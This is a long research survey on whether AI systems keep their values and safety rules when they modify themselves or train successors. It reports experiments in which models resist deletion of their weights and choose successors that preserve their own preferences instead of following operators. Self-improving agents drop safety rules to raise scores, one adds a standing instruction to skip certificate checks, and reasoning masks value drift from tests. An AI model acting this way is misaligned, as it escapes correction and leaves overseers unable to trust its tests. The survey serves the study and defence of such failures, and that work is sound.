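Rice's theorem, published in 1953, implies that no program can correctly report, for every AI system, whether it has kept a given property of its behavior. The theorem applies to any property that concerns what programs do, rather than how they are written, and that some programs have and others lack.

Suppose a checking program could tell whether any given program will ever order someone to burn a book. For any program M, we could write a new program that simulates M and gives the order if, and only if, M finishes. Running the checker on the new program would then tell us whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every M, so the checker cannot exist.

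Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to self-modification. Let P be a safety property, and let a fixed rule turn each system into its successor. If the rule removes P from at least one system that has it, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether the next step will make it gain or lose P. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe. This goes further than the theorem, which doesn't cover a rule that never removes P. For example, a system that can rewrite everything except its output filter could keep changing forever while every output still passed the judge.

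The theorem also leaves people free to choose programs they can check. The online post *design implement and verify* points out that someone building a calculator needs only one program that adds, not a way to sort all possible programs into those that add and those that don't. They can also avoid writing a program whose behaviour is hard to determine. Melo and colleagues similarly suggest building AI systems out of parts and operations already proved to preserve the desired property. A checker may also reject every program it can't verify, as the Gödel machine does. In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber notes that a machine considering a rewrite need only prove which option has the higher value, without calculating either value exactly.

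Rice's theorem is not the main obstacle with neural networks, because an ordinary network always finishes its calculation and, if its input has L bits, one could in principle check all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs. But an input of just 100 characters at 8 bits each allows more than 10<sup>240</sup> possibilities. Even with unlimited time, one would still lack an exact definition of the values to check for.

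### How small risks add up

Any practical check will sometimes approve a bad edit, and a self-modifying system takes that risk with every edit. If each edit keeps the system's values intact with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* edits all do so with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 99% chance that the values stay intact through 1,000 edits, *p* must be the thousandth root of 0.99, or about 0.99999, which allows about one failure in 100,000 edits.

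| Failure rate per edit | Intact after 100 edits | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Testing can hardly establish that fewer than one in 100,000 self-modifications fails to preserve an AI's values. To be 95% confident of that, testers would have to see about 300,000 trial edits without a failure, and they would have to be able to recognise a failure. This is why *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* considers statistical testing unsuitable for edits that could be catastrophic, and calls for methods that don't add a significant independent risk with every edit.

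Real edits are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the checking method has a flaw that ruins all 1,000 edits, and that otherwise no edit fails. Each edit still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, but the chance that all of them succeed is 99.9%, compared with 37% if they were independent. The expected number of bad edits is one in both cases. Correlation this strong makes it less likely that any edit fails, but it also means that any failure would affect every edit.

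Review is less reliable when the checkers' errors are correlated. If two reviewers each miss 1% of bad edits and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. If they always miss the same edits, as two copies of one model might, the pair still misses 1%.

The failure rate can also change over time. If it started at 1 in 1,000 and fell tenfold with each edit, the total risk would stay below 0.12% no matter how many edits followed. A system that gets better at checking its own changes might lower its failure rate in this way, though not necessarily so quickly. But in the worst case that Tětek and colleagues constructed, the possible loss grows with each step.

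Repair makes a bigger difference. Suppose each edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spoiling the system's values, and that once they are spoiled, people have a 10% chance per edit of noticing and restoring them. In the long run, the probability that the values are intact at any given time is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.001) ≈ 99%.

The system would still act on the wrong values for about ten edits each time, which could be long enough to do permanent harm. Repair also requires that people can detect the change and still correct the system. If one failure in ten made either impossible, the chance of an irreparable failure within 1,000 edits would be about 9%. The loss of responsiveness to correction that Wang and colleagues describe would be one such failure.

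### How consistent are language models to begin with?

Before testers blame an edit for a changed verdict, they need to know how often the model's verdicts change without one. Rewording the question is often enough to change a verdict. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reworded a sample of moral dilemmas twice and recorded each model's most common answer to each wording. That answer was the same for all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of the dilemmas. But rankings of the dilemmas by the model's stance had a correlation of at least 0.87 between wordings, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

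*From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found inconsistent moral answers that earlier studies had missed by framing each question only one way. Models also give inconsistent answers to other kinds of questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found conflicting answers in up to 47% of sets of paraphrases, even with the models' random sampling turned off.

*Incoherent by Design?* used a harder test and found contradiction rates of up to 78%. It gave three fairly small models variants of the same scenario under a single ethical theory, translated their answers into formal logic with the help of AI agents and human annotators, and looked for contradictions. Some of the contradictions may not reflect unstable values, because the variants raised slightly different moral tensions and the translation could introduce errors.

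Consistency alone also doesn't show that a model's judgments are sound or hard to shift. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes models that became "decisive but pliable" after training on moral arguments they had graded themselves. A pliable model may give the same verdict however the options are presented, yet change it to fit a user's premises.

Changing the language has mixed effects. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that models kept similar moral priorities in English and Chinese, with an average correlation of 0.88, but judged more leniently in Chinese. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared six languages and found less stability, as moral values such as care influenced the models' judgments differently in different languages. A model's priorities may often be steadier than its individual verdicts, but a test that compared only priorities could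 miss an important change, such as a model becoming more lenient about every offence while still ranking them in the same order.

Models behind commercial services can also change without notice. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical prompts after two to four weeks and found that Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% to 98.8% of the time. A GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time after a gap of days. The study also found that behaviour had changed under an unchanged model name, but could not determine why. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed (reported by Jerry Kaplan of Stanford in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026). Across versions, *Differences in the Moral Foundations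 of Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable models departed further from a human baseline, though the sample was small.

### Measuring drift against a baseline

Kaplan tried to separate real drift from this background variation. He trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He then asked each copy 30 unrelated questions, each worded six ways, to see whether it would turn down resources or powers that its task didn't require. Each copy answered the full set twice, and its two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so noise alone can produce apparent drift of about that size.

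Kaplan tested the model with and without step-by-step reasoning before it answered. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between its share of acceptable answers and that of a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
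| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The copy trained on 75% harmful answers would have passed a test of whether its values had stayed the same, as long as reasoning was on. With reasoning off, the same copy gave acceptable answers far less often. The model's measured internal activity also shifted more as the share of harmful training answers grew. Reasoning evidently kept most of the change from showing in the answers, although meaningless filler text in its place also seemed to hide some of it.

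To reliably detect a change half as large, the test needs four times as many questions. A single overall score can hide drift. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the combined score didn't change, although the scores for two of the seven clearly did.

Kaplan caused the drift deliberately and used only two small models, so the numbers may not apply to larger systems or to changes that a system makes to itself. But the difference between the two columns matters for any agent that can edit its own settings. If the agent turned off its reasoning to save time or money, a change in its values that earlier tests missed could start to affect what it does.

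## Do language models keep their values when they edit themselves?

Jerry Kaplan changed his models' values on purpose by training them on harmful answers. When language models choose the edits themselves, they mostly keep the wording of their values, but researchers have rarely tested whether their behavior also stays the same. Models can also change later models by writing their training data. A trait sometimes passes to the next model through data unrelated to it, and sometimes fades.

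### Six models rewrite their instructions

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite theirs: Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Grok-4 from xAI, and Gemini-3 Pro from Google. Each run began with an empty prompt and repeated the same loop:

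1. The model reads its current prompt and drafts a new one.
2. It holds test conversations with a copy of itself that uses the draft.
3. It writes down what it found, then rejects the draft or adopts it as the next version.
4. If it adopts the draft, it leaves a message for the version that takes over.

The model could end the run by declaring that no further change would help. Otherwise the run normally ended after 20 versions.

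Each model did three runs under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations. Under the "freedom" instruction, the model had no goal and could decline to do anything. Under the "happiness" instruction, it was asked to create a happier version of itself. Under the "improvement" instruction, it was asked to create a better version and to decide for itself what "better" meant.

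| Model | Runs it ended itself (of 9) | Average number of versions | Test conversations per version | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 14.1 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 3.0 | 18.4 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 12.6 | 5.0 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 13.7 | 2.7 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 17.7 | 5.3 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 18.0 | 2.8 | 4% |

Both Claude models ended all their runs, usually within three versions. GPT-4o ended only one in nine, or 11%. To see whether the limit of 20 had cut it off too early, Stroganov let one of its improvement runs continue to 101 versions, and it still didn't stop. (The table counts that run as 20 versions in the average.)

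The instruction generally mattered less than the model. However, models ended 15 of the 18 runs with the freedom instruction and only 7 of the 18 with the improvement instruction. Grok-4 ended every freedom and happiness run but no improvement run.

The models that kept editing longest did so in different ways. GPT-4o kept its prompt at 200 to 300 words and swapped the vocabulary. Its version 50 had the same eight sections as version 49, with "Enhanced" changed to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic". GPT-4o called this a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 once added only the words "health literacy" and called the result a genuine step forward. In one happiness run, Gemini took on a series of characters that each criticized the previous one. For example, the Gardener replaced the Weaver, objecting that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow.

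The Claude models stopped early, tested most and rejected most of their drafts. Gemini rarely stopped, but it also rejected 44% of its drafts. These patterns are only suggestive because each combination of model and instruction had three runs, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Stopping limits the number of edits that could go wrong, but it doesn't show that a model has kept its values.

### Which values stayed in the prompts

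Stroganov measured values in two ways. One was a program that searched every version for families of related words, such as "honest", "truth" and "sincere" for honesty. This method is crude because it matched parts of words. The safety family included "harm", so a prompt about "harmony" counted as mentioning safety.

In the other method, a language model split the first and last prompts of each run into single statements, marked each statement as moving towards something good or away from something bad, and named its theme. Stroganov sorted the themes into 21 values and counted a value as shared if, for every model, it appeared in the last prompts of at least five of the nine runs. Clarity, curiosity and honesty met this standard. Helpfulness narrowly missed it because only four of GPT-4o's runs expressed that value. No model wrote down a value that favoured deception, manipulation or the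 pursuit of power.

The shared values were already present in the first versions, and GPT-4o still used words associated with them after 100 changes. But the standard is lenient, since a model could leave honesty out of four of nine final prompts and still pass. GPT-4o passed partly because Stroganov counted words such as "accurate" and "transparent" as references to honesty.

The word search found more change between successive versions, with at least one of four main word families (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) disappearing from one version to the next in 22 of the 54 runs. The Claude models lost words mainly by shortening their prompts. In one happiness run, Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The new prompt keeps honesty but drops helpfulness and uncertainty. GPT-4o and Gemini added value words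 about as often as they dropped them.

To find out where the values came from, Stroganov asked five of the models (Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available) about their values, with no system prompt and no chance to edit anything. Each model's final prompts overlapped more with its own answers than with the other models' answers, though only by 0.03 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were apparently writing down values they already had from training. It is therefore less surprising that the words persisted, because the same unchanged network wrote every version and could easily put back a word that an earlier edit had removed.

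### Were the changes improvements?

Stroganov also tested whether the changes that models adopted in the improvement runs led to better answers, using 76 comparisons from five models. In each comparison, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced each. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the verdict counted only if it chose the same answer both times.

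| Model | New version better | New version worse | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 42 |

The total includes 16 comparisons between a model's first prompt and no prompt, and the first prompt did better in nine of them. The other 60 compared one written prompt with the next, and the new version did better in only nine and worse in 11. The Claude models look best in the table largely because of their first prompts. They stopped editing so soon that there were only six comparisons of their later edits. The new version was better in two, worse in two and not reliably different in two.

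GPT-5.1 made its answers worse more often than better. Its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the older version's shorter, more concrete answers. For GPT-4o, the judge found no reliable difference in any of the 20 comparisons. Its answers may have stayed equally good, but the result would also have been the same if the judge had always picked whichever answer came first.

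None of the models allowed for luck in its own tests. Stroganov searched 631 notes and justifications from the improvement runs and found none that mentioned that a single good conversation might be a fluke. No model repeated a test. A model that can't tell whether an edit has improved its answers is unlikely to notice if an edit has made its values slightly worse.

### Why keeping the words is weak evidence

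The judges chose the better answer, not the more honest one, so the experiment didn't test whether the models acted on the values in their prompts. A prompt can keep the word "honest" but add an exception for truths that might upset someone, and it can include a value without using the usual words for it. Sonnet never presented safety as a value in its nine runs, but the Claude models' prompts included safety as a rule. To test how the models act, researchers would have to put the first and last versions in the same situations, including some where a lie would be convenient, and compare what they do.

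Some evidence suggests that written values affect an agent's work. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents different values, such as openness or conservation, and let some of the agents revise them as they worked. The range of average final scores was three times as wide when the values were fixed as when the agents could revise them. Those that could revise their values may have edited away some of their differences, but the scores measured programming, so they can't show which values the agents ended up with.

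Editing a prompt is also a weaker test of stability than editing weights. The network that processes the prompt stays the same, so its training still shapes every answer, and deleting the prompt restores the original behavior. Editing the weights changes the system that processes the instructions, writes the next edit and evaluates the result.

Some language models can already edit their own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters added random noise to their weights and guessed at a different edit when a test showed that the noise hurt performance. A model with 27 billion parameters instead measured a direction in its own internal activity and edited its weights along it. The experiment tested the edited models on problem solving, so it doesn't show how such edits affect values.

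### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mention it. If a model writes training data for its successor, it could pass on a value that nobody would find by reading the data. The experiment has five steps, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated with models that anyone can download:

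1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love pandas, for example.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes any answer that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers.
4. A "student" trains on 10,000 of these answers. It starts with the same weights as the teacher but never sees the instruction about pandas.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a student that trained on numbers from a model without the instruction.

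The effect can be very large. When the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump instead of an animal, a student built on the Qwen model named Trump in about 78% of its answers, while the comparison student did so in 0.06%. The hidden preference was not obvious from the numbers. A simple classifier trained to tell the panda teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

But the effect is uneven. Qwen student models became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teacher models that favored those animals. Chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers did, and the Ministral model showed almost no effect.

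In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a common training shortcut that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. They found that the effect was weak when the addition was very small or very large, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the prompt it had trained with, but in only 13% with an empty prompt, compared with 9% before training. A developer might avoid this form of the effect by training all of a successor's weights.

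*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for how a student model picks up a teacher model's preferences by training on numbers the teacher generated. A preference corresponds partly to a direction in a network's internal activity, and pushing the student in that direction helps it imitate the teacher's numbers. Part of the direction is specific to each model, so the effect is weaker between different models. Traits the researchers couldn't bring out by pushing the original model's activity directly, such as a love of giraffes, also failed to pass to students.

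Later experiments found that models can pass on more than simple preferences in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60% after training on unrelated data, although students never matched their teachers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students often came to prefer a colour similar to the teacher's favourite, so a check for the teacher's exact trait could miss the change.

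A model can also pass on a preference by grading another model's outputs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs and received only a score for each one from the judge, yet it took on the judge's hidden preference. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model. Using an unrelated model as the grader may therefore help, but it isn't a complete safeguard. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied how harmful tendencies pass from a teacher to a student through harmless data. The transfer was strongest when a model from the teacher's family had written the data, but it was still substantial when a model from another family had written it.

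### Political and religious leanings

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran an experiment closer to ordinary development, where companies often train a small model on a larger one's answers. They trained pairs of teacher models to side with opposing groups on survey questions that divide them, such as Democrats and Republicans, or groups that differ in religion or education. Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, one each for common sense, general knowledge and mathematics. They trained student models from three model families on those answers alone.

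In every combination of teachers, test and student, the students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers', even when student and teacher came from different model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between models when the training data cover a broad range of subjects, which may explain why opinions transfer more widely through test answers than through lists of numbers.

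Liu and colleagues also found that two models with similar opinions can differ in how easily those opinions can be reversed. They trained some models to side with Republicans, then with Democrats in a second round. When the researchers weakened the effect of the second round, these models switched 59% of their Democratic answers to Republican ones. Models trained to side with Democrats in both rounds switched only 1%. A survey of a successor's opinions could therefore fail to distinguish a model with secure values from one whose values a small edit would reverse.

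### What happens over many generations

If each model trains the next, a small bias might grow with every generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. They gave a model one of the traits and trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. Another model scored the trait's strength out of 100. They counted a trait as growing if its score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth generation or later.

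When every new model started from the original weights and learned from documents its predecessor had written, the trait usually held steady or faded, and it grew in only 12 of 270 trials. With enough training data, one trait, a mystical and gushing tone, lasted at least 20 generations. The few models whose traits grew often became incoherent, and one ended up answering in strings of lucky emojis.

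By contrast, traits grew in many runs when each model continued from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. The models stayed fairly coherent as this happened. Going back to the original weights in each generation stopped almost all of the growth. The danger is greatest for a developer who keeps updating the same model with user feedback, because users may reward flattery every time.

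Roe and colleagues find the first result reassuring because it suggests that harmful traits seldom grow by accident. But good values could fade too, so the result is less reassuring for anyone who wants to preserve them.

### When a model chooses its successor's training

In these experiments, researchers decided how to train each new model, but Hao and Ho (2026) let models decide in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They first trained copies of five models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Some copies were taught that "I" meant their weights, and others that it meant their current process, model family, goal or preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions.

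The training still affected which changes the models resisted. Copies that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject a plan to delete those weights. Resistance to having their preferences replaced rose by 24 points in copies that identified with their preferences, but resistance to a new goal rose by only 8 points in copies that identified with their goal.

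Hao and Ho then offered each copy six sets of training examples for a successor. Each set taught a different idea of what "I" means. The copy could use equal amounts of each set or increase one to half of the total. Copies increased the set that matched their own idea of themselves in 67% to 88% of their answers, depending on what they had learned.

In 96% of cases in another scenario, the original models chose a successor that would follow its human operator. Copies that identified with their goal did so in only 46% of cases, and in 44% they chose to train the successor as a continuation of themselves. But in 98% of cases where the scenario made an original model the last holder of its preferences, the model chose a successor with the same preferences.

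The models gave multiple-choice answers about imaginary successors, and they might choose differently if they were really running the training. Hao and Ho didn't train any of the successors, so the experiment can't show whether a model that tries to pass on its values would succeed. To test that, researchers would have to carry out the training a model chose and compare the successor's behavior with the original model's.

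## Do safety rules survive in agents that improve by trial and test?

The models in Stroganov's experiment decided for themselves whether to keep an edit to their instructions. Most self-improving agents use an acceptance test instead, which runs the edited version on a set of tasks and keeps it if it does well enough. A safety rule that doesn't help with those tasks can disappear, even if neither the agent nor its developers are trying to remove it.

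### Tests instead of proofs

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test, because in practice nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system will help. Their system starts with one coding agent that can run commands and edit files, but its language model's weights never change. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats this loop:

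1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks and gets a score.
5. If the new agent's code runs and it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

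Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

The condition for joining the archive is lenient because a weak agent may have better descendants. The coding score is used mainly to choose parents. Neither the condition nor the score would show that an agent had become more willing to help with something harmful, so safety depended on protections outside the loop, such as isolating the agents and supervising the experiments.

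The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents couldn't change the human-written procedure for suggesting improvements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed this limit in *Hyperagents* (2026). A hyperagent is a single program containing both the part that does tasks and the part that proposes changes, so it can also change how it improves itself. Some hyperagents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their scores. Hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were also better at producing agents to grade mathematics. In the main experiments, hyperagents still couldn't change how the system scored them or chose parents for new agents.

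A flaw that an agent picks up from its tests can remain after those tests end. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026), who gave a hyperagent tasks with self-signed security certificates, which web software normally rejects. The hyperagent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on clean tests.

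### How a rule can vanish by accident

Suppose the book-loving agent has a rule to ask its owner before throwing out a damaged book, and the acceptance test counts how many books it sorts in an hour. Asking takes time, so an edit that deletes the rule raises the score and passes. If the owner always answers at once, the rule doesn't slow the agent down, but the edited version may still sort a few more books by chance and pass.

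So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, call these two processes selection and drift. Let *g* be the average gain per task from deleting a rule, *n* the number of tasks in the test, and σ the spread of the difference between the two versions on a single task. The strength of the evidence for the edit is then

*z* = *g* × √*n* / σ

A simple acceptance test keeps any version that solves more tasks than its parent. It passes the deletion with a probability of about Φ(*z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A stricter test requires a statistically significant gain, usually at the 5% level, and passes the deletion with a probability of about Φ(*z* − 1.64). With an invented spread of 0.5, the probabilities are:

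| Gain from deleting the rule | Tasks in the test | Simple test keeps the deletion | Significance test keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any number | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 84% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 98% | 64% |

Requiring a statistically significant improvement before accepting a change protects safety rules that don't reduce the agent's performance. If a rule does reduce performance, a larger test makes the agent more likely to delete it, because the real gain from deletion is easier to detect.

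### Misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for "misevolution", their term for harmful side effects of self-improvement. They studied agents that changed their own model, memory, tools or workflow, and tried a remedy for each kind of change.

| What changed | What counted as unsafe | Remedy | Effect of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, through training on self-written tasks | complying with harmful requests | further safety training | safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75% |
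| Memory of past coding work | writing malicious code | a reminder to treat memories only as references | refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9% |
| Tools taken from the internet | accepting software with hidden malicious code | an instruction to check safety first | refusals rose from 7.28% to 69.0% in one model |
| Workflow for coding tasks | writing malicious code | a safety instruction at the step that picks an answer | refusals rose from 5.6% to 13.1% |

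In the model experiments, models trained with a method called Absolute-Zero wrote coding tasks, solved them and trained on the results. Safety fell in every model tested. The researchers checked two of the models every ten training steps and found a gradual decline. The decline happened even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

They found a similar loss in SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by practising on tasks based on its own failures. They tested it on 140 cases involving harmful instructions or dangers such as phishing websites, and recorded what it intended and what it completed. SEAgent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing links before the extra training, but did neither afterwards and carried out the harmful instructions.

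Memory made a coding agent refuse far fewer requests for malicious code, with no change to its weights. The agent worked on 50 programming problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had learned. With those summaries in its context, it refused 54.4% of such requests, down from 99.4%. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

A simulated customer-service agent changed more suddenly. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60 it associated refunds with high ratings, and its safety had dropped sharply. In other tests, the researchers wrote the agents' past experiences by hand. One medical agent, given a history in which reassurance was rewarded, suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound.

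The workflow experiment shows how an edit can weaken safety even when it contains nothing about safety. A search program spent 20 rounds improving the steps an agent followed on ordinary coding problems. The winning workflow generated three answers and picked one. When the request was for malicious code, the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

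The tool experiments are weaker evidence of decline because Shao and colleagues didn't compare the agents with earlier versions that had handled the same cases safely. The agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but they may never have been careful enough.

### Rules that cover for one another

People often give an agent several rules against the same harm, in case one fails. So and colleagues studied what happens to such rules in an agent that keeps login details for several people. Sometimes the note for an app contains somebody else's details, and using them counts as harm. The agent has four rules:

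- label every note with its owner's name;
- use noted login details only if they match the requester's own;
- check the account after logging in;
- never act on anyone else's account.

So and colleagues count a set of rules as safe if it keeps the harm rate to 5% or less. With the DeepSeek model they used, either labelling or matching alone is enough to keep the agent safe. If an edit deletes the labelling rule, matching still prevents the harm, and a test of current behaviour finds almost nothing wrong. They call this a masked deletion. It still reduces the agent's margin, which is the smallest number of further deletions that would make it unsafe. The full set of four rules has a margin of two.

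The researchers ran 411 improvement loops. In 393 of them, a program proposed deleting one randomly chosen rule in each generation. The acceptance test usually had 40 tasks, each with a 10% chance of containing a trap. The table shows six loops for each of four acceptance tests. It also shows how often the final agents misused login details when a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, replaced DeepSeek.

| An edit passes if the new version | Loops ending unsafe | Average margin left | Misuse with the weaker model |
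|---|---|---|---|
| solves more tasks | 5 | 0.33 | 48% |
| solves more tasks and passes a harm check of 120 runs | 0 | 1.17 | 21% |
| solves more tasks and would stay safe without any one rule | 0 | 1.33 | 4% |
| has a statistically significant gain | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The harm check kept the agents safe when they ran on DeepSeek, but it let them lose much of their safety margin. The weaker model, Qwen3-30B, relied mainly on the labels, so it caused harm once the labels were gone. This result may not apply to every change of model, because Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks and the loss of margin made little difference with two stronger models.

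Requiring significance worked well here because the rules hardly affected task success. But in a simulated maintenance job, where harm meant deleting an entry still in use, following the rules used up the agent's steps. With three steps per task, it solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all its rules and 100% with none. The significance test then often allowed the agent to delete the rule about asking the owner first, the only rule that was enough by itself to prevent harm. When So and colleagues made that rule lower task success by 15 percentage points, all six loops stayed safe with 20 tasks per test, and all six became unsafe with 40.

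As a remedy, keeping the safety text fixed took fewer resources than checking what would happen without each rule. In four loops, a language model could rewrite everything except the safety text. The final agents from these loops kept all the rules and solved more ordinary tasks than agents from the loops where the model could rewrite the safety text too. But one of the agents with fixed safety text added a tip against extra account checks elsewhere in its instructions.

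The existing optimiser GEPA showed a similar weakness without any planted deletions. It kept the credential rules word for word in all three optimisation runs, but in two it also added an instruction to log in with stored details. The two resulting agents did no harm with DeepSeek. With Qwen3-30B, one misused login details in 2 of 40 runs and the other in 5 of 40, while the original agent never did so in 80. Because So and colleagues planted most of the deletions in their own loops, their results show how acceptance tests respond to lost rules but don't measure how often agents in use lose them.

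### Why unsafe versions stay in use

An agent sometimes finds a fault and acts on it anyway. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models optimise programs that check permission before acting. They counted a program as unsafe if it did anything unauthorised. They also checked that it completed permitted work, so that it couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

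The original program checks permission before every action. To save time, an optimised version stores the answer and checks again only when the version number of the user's access token changes, and it passed every test. The researchers then added a kind of permission that someone else could withdraw without changing that number. The optimised program kept acting after losing permission, while the original remained correct. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe, although nobody had edited them since they passed.

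An unsafe program can keep being selected because of its earlier scores. This happened in 22 of 48 further runs, some of which used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine, even though the archive in each of those 22 runs also contained a correct program. Selecting by the current tests gave a program that passed them in all 48 runs, but six of the selected programs were unsafe on new combinations of events.

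An unsafe program can also stay in use because every proposed replacement fails. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 two attempts to repair each of the same 42 unsafe programs. GPT failed both attempts on six programs, and Sonnet failed both on eight. A loop that keeps the current program when it rejects all replacements would have left an unsafe program in use in all 14 cases, whereas returning to the original program restored safety in every case.

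The original was often a better starting point for repairs too. Three other models tried to repair the 42 programs over six generations. Fourteen programs remained unsafe when the models edited the failed versions, compared with one when they edited the originals. The advantage varied between models, and one model repaired all its programs either way.

Programs could be kept safe and still gain from optimisation. In a larger experiment, those that had to pass the full tests in every generation all ended up correct and cut running costs by over 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing. Returning to an earlier version that passed the current tests worked about as well. Zhang and colleagues recommend pausing the agent if no version passes. These remedies depend on accurate tests, and every program in the study started from a correct original.

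### Lost safeguards and changed values

An agent's values determine its goals, while a safeguard limits how it pursues them. An agent can lose a rule to ask before deleting files and still keep the goal of doing what its user wants.

In most of these experiments, the agents lost safeguards. In the permission and login experiments, the agents were safe with their original programs or rules, and the language models' weights stayed the same. The weights also stayed the same in Shao and colleagues' memory and workflow experiments.

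Two of their other results come closer to a change in values. In the first, the customer-service agent in effect began to pursue high ratings instead of fair refunds. But this new aim depended on its memory, and in related tests with handwritten experiences, no model behaved unsafely without those experiences. In the second, self-training changed the model's weights, but researchers can't tell from a lower refusal rate whether a model cares less about harm or has just become more inclined to complete any task. To find out, they would also have to test what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

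### When correction stops generalising

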